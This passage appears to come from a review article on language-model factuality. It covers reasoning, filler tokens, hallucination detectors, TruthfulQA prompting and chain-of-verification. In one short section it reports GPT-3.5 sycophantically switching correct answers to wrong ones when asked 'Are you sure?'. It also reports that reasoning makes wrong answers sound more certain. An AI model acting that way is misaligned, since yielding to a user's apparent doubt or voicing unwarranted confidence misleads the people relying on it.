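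The R1 distillation in Ma and Hewitt's experiment supports the same conclusion, since it did no worse with reasoning on. So the losses in Yao and colleagues' table are better evidence about training methods than about the effect of reasoning before answering.

Reasoning models also did badly on a test with invented subjects. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about more than 60,000 terms and names that do not exist, such as "levamisole dermatitis". There were no facts to recall, so the test measured only whether models abstained, and any other response counted as a hallucination. Reasoning models often abstained less than smaller general-purpose models, but so did larger models and models specialised in medicine or law. The difference may therefore come from size or training rather than from reasoning.

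Making a model reason for longer on real questions can have a downside. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, increased the amount of reasoning in 14 models on SimpleQA and two other closed-book tests. Most of the prompts told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise say "I don't know". Accuracy mostly stayed flat. The exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which gained over 6 points on SimpleQA, apparently because the lowest reasoning limit had cut their reasoning short.

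Wrong answers often became more common with more reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B and by over 15 in GPT-5 mini. In GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had abstained on at lower effort. In one example, it first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then added invented supporting details and expressed fair confidence in the wrong date. Grok-3 mini, however, gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning. In 93% of the SimpleQA cases where it avoided an earlier error, it abstained.

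Zhao, Hooi and Ng also argue mathematically that extra computation cannot give a fixed model information about an arbitrary fact that the model does not already contain. Switching reasoning on can still improve scores within that limit, because a model can contain a fact but fail to produce it in a direct answer. They add that thinking can still be better than no thinking, but that the gains from additional thinking level off.

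Much of the dispute therefore depends on how abstentions are scored. Yao and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, report accuracy, which counts an abstention the same as a false answer. GPT-OSS-20B's extra false answers on SimpleQA would barely change its accuracy, because most of them replaced abstentions, which also score zero.

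## Experiments that change the reasoning text

Turning reasoning on and off in one model shows whether reasoning raises its factuality scores, but not why. When the model reasons, it processes more text before it answers, and that text may contain useful facts. It also runs in thinking mode, where it may have had more training. Gekhman and colleagues separated these factors by replacing the model's reasoning with other text and having it answer again.

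### Results over many attempts

They first measured the gain from thinking mode that they wanted to explain. Three hybrid models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, each question 100 times with thinking mode off and 100 times with it on. The EntityQuestions items asked for a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label, a book's author or a person's spouse. Thinking mode raised pass@k for every model on both tests, and the gain was often larger at high k than for a single attempt. Qwen3-32B's pass@k on SimpleQA Verified nearly doubled at some values of k.

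Studies of mathematics and programming usually find that reasoning training improves pass@k only at small k, which suggests that it mainly raises the probability of answers the model could already find. The factual gains persisted up to k = 100, so Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets the model produce answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. In practice, "effectively unreachable" means very unlikely. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, and one with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance.

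Some of Qwen's gain may come from its sampling settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same settings in both modes, but Qwen3-32B used the settings its developer recommends for each mode. These limit sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability with thinking on and 80% with it off. The stricter limit removes rare answers, which pass@k depends on at high k.

To summarise each pair of curves in one number, the researchers averaged the relative gain over all values of k up to $N = 100$, weighting each by k. If $a_k$ is pass@k with thinking on and $b_k$ is pass@k with it off, the measure is

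$$\Omega = \frac{2}{N(N+1)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} k\left(\frac{a_k}{b_k} - 1\right).$$

Values of k above 70 carry half of the weight and the first ten about 1%, so the measure barely reflects the results for a user who asks once. It also gives more weight to gains from low starting scores, since a rise from 20% to 30% counts three times as much as a rise from 60% to 70%. This may partly explain why Ω was higher for less capable models and higher on SimpleQA Verified than on EntityQuestions.

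If reasoning helped by breaking questions into steps, questions with several steps should gain the most. SimpleQA Verified labels 903 of its 1,000 questions as single-step. Gekhman and colleagues called a question complex if it was labeled as having several steps or requiring reasoning. They found no evidence that complex questions gained more than simple ones, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro they could not rule out that complex questions gained nothing. The complex group was small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. But reasoning clearly helped on simple questions, which have little to break down.

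### Filler in place of reasoning

The remaining experiments used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table lists what the model had before it when it answered.

| Condition | Thinking mode | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | off | none |
| Full reasoning | on | the model's own reasoning |
| Short filler | on | "Let me think.", once |
| Long filler | on | "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original reasoning |
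| Facts in the prompt | off | facts taken from the reasoning |
| Facts as reasoning | on | the same facts, in place of the reasoning |

The long filler contains no information about the question, yet it raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% with direct answers to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The filler repeats one fixed sentence, so the gain cannot come from sampling more varied reasoning.

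Part of the gain could come from thinking mode itself. The short filler controls for this because it uses the same mode and also contains no reasoning. The long filler consistently did better, so the amount of text matters. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with filler of up to 2,048 tokens, apart from small fluctuations, and then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length matched full reasoning across the range of k.

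For a single attempt, however, filler came close to matching full reasoning. The paper reports that full reasoning reached 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, on slightly smaller sets of questions. By those figures, the long filler produced about three quarters of the single-attempt gain on SimpleQA Verified and over four fifths on EntityQuestions. The content of the reasoning presumably matters more for answers that appear only after many attempts.

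One question was about the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. Its reasoning text contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that Gemini could not run. Gemini also answered 2018 with the long filler, but it answered incorrectly with the short filler.

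Gekhman and colleagues attribute the effect to extra computation that the model can do while processing the added tokens. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) proposes instead that meaningless tokens help by shifting a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The result with the short filler makes it less likely that a simple shift explains the whole effect, but a longer filler might also produce a larger shift.

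### Facts in place of reasoning

The original reasoning rarely contained deductions and consisted mostly of candidate answers, related facts or descriptions of a search. Gekhman and colleagues therefore proposed "factual priming", the hypothesis that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall.

To test this, they used Gemini models to extract the facts from each reasoning text. They removed facts that restated the question or that identified either the correct answer or the model's own choice as the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered using only the remaining facts or, as a control, filler of similar length.

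The facts worked much better than the filler. Even with thinking off, they recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. They helped more when thinking was on and they replaced the reasoning text. On EntityQuestions, this replacement matched full reasoning with far less text.

For example, Gemini with thinking off named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave Gemini the other facts with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

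Listing the other nine kings was thus enough for the model to name the tenth. But the question is unusual because it requires counting, and a list of nine kings reduces it to naming the next one. Questions about a spouse or a record label seldom involve such a sequence.

The fact lists could still mention the answer in another context, which might make the model more likely to choose it. When the researchers also removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the lists helped less but still did considerably better than filler.

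### False facts in the reasoning

The facts a model supplies in its reasoning can be wrong, so Gekhman and colleagues extracted them and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each one with web search. They discarded reasoning texts with no facts or with facts the checker could not confirm or refute, and compared the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Test | All intermediate facts correct | At least one false |
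|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

The checker was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if the search found no evidence for it, so some true but obscure facts may count as false. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. A sample of 20 would contain no errors 12% of the time even if one verdict in ten was wrong.

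Question difficulty is a bigger problem, because hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared reasoning that contained a false fact with reasoning that contained only correct facts on the same question. They kept questions with at least ten reasoning texts of each kind and excluded those the model always or never answered correctly. For each question, they plotted the success rate with a false fact against the rate without one. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. The researchers took slopes below 1 as evidence that false facts make a correct answer less likely.

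But sampling noise alone could produce such slopes. The success rate on the horizontal axis may come from as few as ten answers, and random error in that variable flattens a fitted line. Suppose that false facts have no effect, that $p$ is a question's true success rate, and that each question has $n$ reasoning texts with only correct facts. The expected slope is then about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]/n}.$$

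If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this equals $n/(n+2)$, which is 0.83 for $n = 10$, 0.86 for $n = 12$ and 0.96 for $n = 50$. If the rates cluster more around 50%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points instead of 29, the slope would be only 0.84 even with 21 texts per question. Excluding the questions that the model always or never answered correctly narrows the spread in this way.

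Whether noise explains the result therefore depends on how many texts with only correct facts a typical question had, and on how the researchers fitted the line. If they forced it through zero, noise would flatten it much less, to a slope of about 0.95 with ten texts per question. The average difference between the two success rates would be a better test, because this noise does not bias it.

### Choosing reasoning with verified facts

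Another calculation in the paper comes close to that test. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues calculated the chance of a correct answer when they drew only from certain reasoning texts, then averaged these chances over 975 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 961 from EntityQuestions.

| Reasoning texts used | SimpleQA Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
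| Those with facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those with only correct facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Using only reasoning texts with correct facts raised accuracy by 3.4 points on SimpleQA Verified and 2.9 points on EntityQuestions. At least half of each gain came from requiring the text to contain facts, correct or not. Requiring the facts to be correct added 1.1 and 1.4 points, respectively.

All rows cover the same questions, so differences in difficulty cannot explain these gains. The gains suggest that, for a given question, wrong answers are more common when the reasoning text contains false facts. The effect looks much smaller than the raw gaps of 15 and 39 points, though including the texts with only correct facts in the middle row understates the contrast.

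This still does not show that a false fact causes the wrong answer, because poor recall of the subject could cause both. Inserting a false fact into otherwise unchanged reasoning would test this directly.

In practice, this kind of selection needs many reasoning texts per question and a search tool to check them, and the same tool could look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest training models to favour reasoning with correct facts.

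### Detecting false answers after reasoning

Reasoning may reduce the number of false answers but make the remaining ones harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, using detectors that use no outside information and look for signs such as low confidence or disagreement between repeated answers.

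A preliminary experiment used multiple-choice questions. The detector was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The table shows the results without reasoning and with an instruction to think step by step. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, so a low value means high confidence.

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
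| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 97.7 | 24.0 → 6.6 | 86.0 → 77.4 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 90.2 → 95.0 | 26.3 → 13.5 | 79.8 → 74.7 |
| | MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 46.9 → 21.4 | 80.0 → 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 67.7 → 4.9 | 78.2 → 70.2 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 59.3 → 72.4 | 82.6 → 5.5 | 73.1 → 68.3 |
| | MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 80.7 → 10.6 | 71.8 → 64.2 |

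AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher hallucination score $s$ to a random wrong answer than to a random right one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}}).$$

Guessing gives 50%. In all six rows, accuracy and confidence rose while AUROC fell. After reasoning, the DeepSeek model was more confident than Llama but wrong more often. (Llama's MMLU scores are unusually high for a model of its size, so the changes are more informative than the levels.)

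AUROC can fall even if reasoning doesn't disguise any errors. If reasoning mostly corrects the errors that were easy to detect, the remaining ones will be harder to detect on average. But Cheng and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong after reasoning. The model tended to give its answers to these questions low probabilities without reasoning and high probabilities with it. This is better evidence that reasoning makes wrong answers look more certain.

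The trade can still be worthwhile. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's errors fell from about 111 to 27 out of 1,172 questions. A detector would need to catch three quarters of the original errors to leave as few.

The main experiment tested four models, adding Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the two in the table. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and the hallucination test HaluEval, and also summarised news articles. With three reasoning prompts, eight detectors and two ways of deciding whether an answer was correct, there were 768 combinations of model, task and method. AUROC fell in 440 of them (57%), compared with the roughly half expected if reasoning had no effect. The researchers treated TruthfulQA separately, and the effects there varied between models.

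The next table breaks the total down by detector. The published results omit stated certainty for the DeepSeek model and for the summaries.

| Detector | What it uses | Combinations in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | the confidence that the model states when asked | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | the model's judgement of whether its other answers support this one | 68 of 96 (71%) |
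| Sharpness | how concentrated internal activity is across the context | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Perplexity | how improbable the words of the response are | 64 of 96 (67%) |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | contradictions between repeated answers | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Hidden Score | variation in internal states within one response | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| EigenScore | variation in meaning between repeated answers | 48 of 96 (50%) |
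| Attention Score | how the model distributes attention over the text | 41 of 96 (43%) |

Performance fell most for detectors that query the model about its own answer. For example, one model misidentified Walter Matthau's first film. Under a reasoning prompt, its output cited sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling was more informative in this case, because the correct answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 sampled answers for one detector and 1 of 20 for another.

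The result also depends on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. They found that AUROC fell in 67% of the combinations when they compared each answer's wording with the reference answer's, but in only 54% when they compared meaning. Reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's HaluEval accuracy from 30.3% to 36.6% when judged by wording, and from 39.9% to 77.4% when judged by meaning. The large difference between these gains suggests that reasoning changed the form of the answers as well as their correctness. In a check of 150 responses, the automatic scores had rank correlations of only 0.66 to 0.69 with human judgements.

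Cheng and colleagues also found that calibration, the match between a detector's predicted probabilities and how often answers were wrong, worsened in most cases. But they used the internal layers that earlier studies had found best rather than choosing new ones for answers with reasoning, so better-adapted detectors might decline less.

### Detectors adapted to reasoning

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested detectors of that kind on six subjects and five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, subject and prompt, they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from the activity of individual neurons. The step-by-step prompt improved detection in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and subject, worsened it in 6, and left the answers unchanged in the other 6. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose for four models, for example from 0.824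 to 0.995 for Mistral-7B, but fell from 0.805 to 0.698 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The two studies are compatible. Reasoning may change where the signs of an error appear, so a detector designed for direct answers could miss signs that one trained on answers with reasoning can find. The classifiers also selected quite different numbers of neurons under the two prompts. However, an AUROC of 0.995 is suspiciously high for detecting factual errors. Vaddi and Vaddi graded answers by matching text, so a classifier could have scored well partly by recognising responses in the wrong format. The classifiers also worked less well on subjects they weren't trained on, with average AUROC for direct answers falling from 0.783 on the training subject to 0.563 on others.

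Another approach is to look for signs of error in the reasoning text. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) studied models that process images and text. In thinking mode, uncertainty in the reasoning predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.786, and the length of the reasoning predicted them almost as well, at 0.776. Uncertainty in the final answer predicted them worse than chance, so the models tended to be more certain when they were wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a detector called RACE that combines uncertainty in the answer with checks on whether the reasoning is consistent, is coherent and supports the answer.

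### From reasoning models to prompted models

Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with altered reasoning used one reasoning model. An ordinary instruction-tuned model given a chain-of-thought prompt may not benefit from added text in the same way. In early tests, reported in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) found that filler did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, cite similar results on common question-answering and mathematics tests, but warn against assuming that larger models would also fail to benefit.

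Added text does help some later models, but the benefit depends on both the model and the text. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems without reasoning. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition problems from 45% to 51%. On arithmetic, shorter filler raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 43.2% to 56.8% but made no significant difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

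*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used tasks closer to factual recall. It tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, instruction-tuned models without reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought reasoning. One task was to recall a number, such as Mozart's age at death, and add another number to it. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy on this task rose from 54% to about 72%. When the models had to recall both numbers and add them, DeepSeek's accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 24.1%, while Kimi's rose from 27.3% to 35.6%. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, did not improve on the addition tasks.

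Filler seems to have helped DeepSeek combine facts more than recall them. The model improved most, from 31% to 61%, on equations that required no stored facts. When it failed to add two recalled numbers correctly, its internal activity often contained both numbers but not their sum. The prompts included five exemplars with filler, so these results are not evidence about zero-shot prompts.

The fact-list experiment is more relevant to instruction-tuned models, because the facts helped Gemini even with thinking mode off. A chain-of-thought prompt could help in the same way if it leads a model to write down relevant, correct facts. In Cheng and colleagues' study, telling Llama-3.1-8B to think step by step raised its accuracy by 4.7 points on PopQA and 2.2 on TriviaQA when answers were scored by their wording. But the facts in the Gemini experiment came from a model already trained to reason,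 and a weaker model may recall fewer useful facts or more false ones.

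## Tests of common misconceptions and of long answers

Most of the closed-book questions discussed so far ask for a little-known fact, such as a record label or a birthplace, and a model usually fails them because it cannot recall the answer. Other tests check whether a model repeats popular falsehoods that appear often in its training text, or adds unsupported claims to long answers. A prompt that reduces one kind of error may have no effect on another, or may increase it.

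### Truth and informativeness

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans call this an imitative falsehood, a false statement that is likely in the text a model learns to imitate.

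TruthfulQA tested whether the misconceptions made its questions difficult by changing one to three words in each. GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models were more truthful than smaller ones on the altered questions, but mostly less truthful on the originals.

An answer counts as truthful if it avoids stating anything false. "I have no comment" therefore earns full marks for truth, and a model that always gave this reply would score 100%. For this reason the test also measures informativeness, on which the same reply earns 0.1 out of 1 if the question has an answer. Let $T$ be the percentage of true answers, $I$ the percentage of informative ones, $B$ the percentage that are both and $F$ the percentage that are neither. Then

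$$B = T + I - 100 + F.$$

$F$ is close to zero for large models because uninformative answers are seldom false. If a prompt raises truth by 30 points and lowers informativeness by 30, the share of answers that are both true and informative does not rise.

### A zero-shot prompt with six exemplars

Lin, Hilton and Evans describe TruthfulQA as a zero-shot test, but their default prompt contains six questions with answers, which would usually make it few-shot. Five are ordinary trivia questions, such as who was US president in 1955. The sixth asks for the square root of banana, and its answer is "I have no comment". Lin and colleagues call the test zero-shot because the prompt contains no examples from TruthfulQA itself. They suspected that such examples would make a model look more truthful than it is on real tasks.

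The table shows, as percentages, how people graded GPT-3's answers under six prompts. A human participant with internet access answered 94% of the questions they tried truthfully, and 87% both truthfully and informatively.

| Prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| Default (six trivia exemplars) | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| Helpful (an instruction and the same exemplars) | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
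| Harmful (three exemplars by a conspiracy theorist) | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
| Online chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |

The helpful prompt tells the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. It raised the share of true answers by 37.7 percentage points over the default, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2 points. The other 34.5 points came from true answers that gave no useful information. False answers fell from about 80% to 42%, which is still an improvement for a user who would rather have no answer than a false one.

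The harmful prompt lowered both measures. Its exemplars blame the world's problems on secret conspirators and recommend crystals and astrology, and GPT-3 continued in the same manner. Random wrong labels did little harm in the classification experiments by Min and colleagues, but the harmful prompt's exemplars all show the same kind of speaker, which gives the model a consistent pattern to follow.

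GPT-3 was also more truthful with the question alone than with the default exemplars, but the selection of questions accounts for about half of the difference, and the rest could be chance. The authors tested draft questions on GPT-3 with the default prompt and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which biased the comparison against that prompt. This filter left 437 questions, and the authors wrote the other 380 without it. The average truth score was 6.6 points higher without exemplars on all 817 questions, but only 3.1 points higher on the unfiltered ones.

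The paper's best-known result, that larger models are less truthful, also depends on the measure. From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the share of truthful answers fell from 37.0% to 20.4%, while the share of informative answers rose from 72.7% to 97.6%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%.

### Base and tuned models on TruthfulQA

Early comparisons of base and tuned models show how much the baseline's prompt matters. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and cite its sources, then compared it with ordinary GPT-3 under both the default and the helpful prompt. The best WebGPT model gave true answers to 75% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 54%. Compared with the human-graded scores above, its lead in truth is about 55 points over GPT-3 with the default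 prompt but only 17 with the helpful one. Its lead on the combined measure changes much less, from 36 points with the default prompt to 33 with the helpful one.

WebGPT's advantage over GPT-3 comes partly from its access to the web, so it does not measure the effect of tuning alone. The grading also differed, since people graded WebGPT's answers and an automatic grader marked GPT-3's. The researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left about 3% of them empty, and these counted as true.

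In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations and human preferences. The table gives automatic scores, in percent, for the 175-billion-parameter models and uses the paper's labels for the prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-3, true | GPT-3, both | InstructGPT, true | InstructGPT, both |
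|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA prompt | 28.4 | 25.1 | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| Instruction | 57.0 | 22.6 | 81.5 | 49.4 |
| QA and instruction | 43.8 | 24.2 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

On the combined measure, InstructGPT leads by 43.8 points with the first prompt, 26.8 with the second and 7.3 with the third, so the apparent benefit of tuning depends heavily on the prompt.

The instruction, which again recommends "I have no comment" in cases of doubt, increased true but uninformative answers by about 30 points in both models compared with the QA prompt. GPT-3 lost only 2.5 points on the combined measure, so most of its new abstentions replaced false answers. InstructGPT lost 19.5 points, close to the roughly 20 it would have lost by abstaining on a random 30% of the questions. Its abstentions were apparently not concentrated on the questions it would otherwise have answered falsely.

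The prompts that the researchers ran may not match their labels. According to the paper's appendix, the QA prompt has six exemplars. But GPT-3's score of 28.4% is close to the 27.3% that Lin, Hilton and Evans's automatic grader gave it with no exemplars, and well above the 20.6% it gave with six. The score with the instruction (57.0%) almost equals the one for Lin, Hilton and Evans's helpful prompt (57.2%), which does include the exemplars.

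Tuning helped GPT-4 more with common misconceptions than with exam questions. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-4*, reports that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 after training from human feedback. HyperAI, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 59% for the tuned model on the multiple-choice version. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base and tuned models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. Human feedback may have taught the model to reject popular but false answers without adding much knowledge.

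Tuning doesn't always have this effect. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models before and after preference training on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and found that accuracy fell by 25% on average. Most of the loss came from the first stage, supervised training on example answers. The paper describes the decrease as slight in a figure caption, so the 25% is probably relative to the starting score rather than a loss of 25 percentage points.

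### Reasoning prompts and repeated questions

Step-by-step reasoning could help with misconceptions by giving a model the chance to reject a question's false premise before it answers. In *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) added "Let's think step by step" to zero-shot prompts for two instruction-tuned models. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers with reference answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and with the added sentence.

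| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 24.5 → 33.5 | 26.5 → 38.0 |
| HaluEval-QA | 35.6 → 36.8 | 34.0 → 35.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 → 4.0 | 5.5 → 4.5 |
| HalluQA (Chinese) | 8.3 → 6.8 | 32.0 → 33.5 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 15.5 → 19.5 | 28.5 → 29.0 |
| ChineseFactEval | 29.6 → 32.0 | 56.0 → 54.4 |

Both models gained far more on TruthfulQA than on any other test. The TruthfulQA scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions. With a sample that small, Llama's gain of 9 points is only about two standard errors, but Qwen's gain of 11.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The changes on HaluEval-QA and SimpleQA are small enough to be noise.

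Cheng, Li and colleagues did not score informativeness, so some of the TruthfulQA gains may come from answers that are merely more cautious. The grader also affects scores on HaluEval. In the study of hallucination detectors discussed earlier, the same Llama model gained far more from reasoning when the researchers compared the meaning of answers instead of their wording.

A method that works on TruthfulQA may not help on other tests. Cheng, Li and colleagues also tried inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with true answers. They used versions adjusted on TruthfulQA. Llama's score on that test rose by 13 points to 37.5%, but its SimpleQA score fell from 3.0% to 2.0%, and Qwen did worse on all three English tests.

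Asking a model to reconsider its answer can have the opposite effect from asking it to reason first. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and followed each answer with "Are you sure?". Accuracy dropped from about 70% to 45% after one repetition and stayed there over further rounds. Roughly 32.5% of answers changed from right to wrong, and 12.5% from wrong to right. For example, the model first chose the option saying that Canada is independent of the UK, then apologised and chose one saying that it is part of the UK.

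The wording of the follow-up caused the loss, not the repetition. When the researchers repeated the original question instead, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over ten rounds. When they also asked for relevant facts, it rose from 68.7% to 73.7%. They attribute the drop after "Are you sure?" to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to think, and note that every reply to that question began with an apology. But apologies alone cannot explain the results, because they began 44% of replies to the repeated question and none of the replies to the request for facts, yet accuracy rose by about 5 points in both cases.

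Krishna and colleagues also suggest that a wrong answer already in the conversation acts like an exemplar with a wrong label, which would explain why accuracy did not recover in later rounds. Asking for revisions also had mixed effects on the newer models in the 2025 study. With Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer, Llama gained 6 points on TruthfulQA and lost 7.4 on HaluEval-QA. Qwen lost half a point on TruthfulQA and gained 1.8 on HaluEval-QA.

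### Known faults of TruthfulQA

Some of the test's reference answers are open to dispute. Lin, Hilton and Evans recruited a checker, who chose a different answer from theirs on 7 of 100 questions. They also marked 6% of the human participant's answers as false. They attribute some of these cases to haste and revised 43 questions, but still estimate that people would disagree with 2% to 6% of their evaluations. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore reflect disputed questions.

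The original automatic grader, a version of GPT-3 trained on human judgements, agreed with people on 96% of GPT-3's answers to the default prompt but only 80% of its answers to the blog-post prompt. It marked 40.5% of the blog-post answers true, while human graders marked 35.7% true. It had trouble with long and qualified answers, which reasoning prompts tend to produce.

That grader is no longer available because OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 models it ran on. *LoFiT* (2024) and *TruthFlow* (2025) both use GPT-4 with their own prompts instead, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. *LoFiT* points out that "I have no comment" is among the reference answers for many questions, so a grader that only checks whether an answer matches the references will accept it.

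The same paper describes the product of truth and informativeness as the measure of overall quality. Multiplying the two averages can be misleading. For GPT-3 with the helpful prompt, 58.1% times 63.3% is 36.8%, but only 21.4% of its answers were both true and informative.

Researchers still use TruthfulQA to compare tuned models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists zero-shot scores of 67.0% for Qwen2-72B Instruct, 62.9% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 51.6% for Gemma 2 27B. It suggests that training with AI feedback may explain Qwen's lead, but the three models also differ in size and data. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. Scores can also vary with the prompt and the version of the test that the evaluation software uses.

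Some newer work on truthfulness uses tests other than TruthfulQA. *TruthRL* (2025) trains models to recognise what they don't know and evaluates them on four other sets of factual questions. It reports accuracy, hallucination and uncertainty separately.

### Checking the claims in a long answer

In a long answer, a model has to decide how much to say as well as what is true. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can find its own errors by asking itself separate questions. The method has four steps:

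1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the results into account.

For example, the model's draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model correctly answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list. On such list questions, about 17% of the names in the few-shot drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly.

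Dhuliawala and colleagues ran the method on the base model Llama 65B, with exemplars that demonstrated each step. They compared it with the same model given ordinary exemplars and with the tuned Llama 2 70B Chat without exemplars. The table shows the results for biographies. Multiplying FActScore (the percentage of supported claims) by the average number of facts gives the approximate numbers in the last two columns.

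| Model and prompt | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, zero-shot | 41.3 | 64.9 | 26.8 | 38.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, zero-shot with reasoning | 41.1 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama 65B, few-shot | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 65B, verification | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

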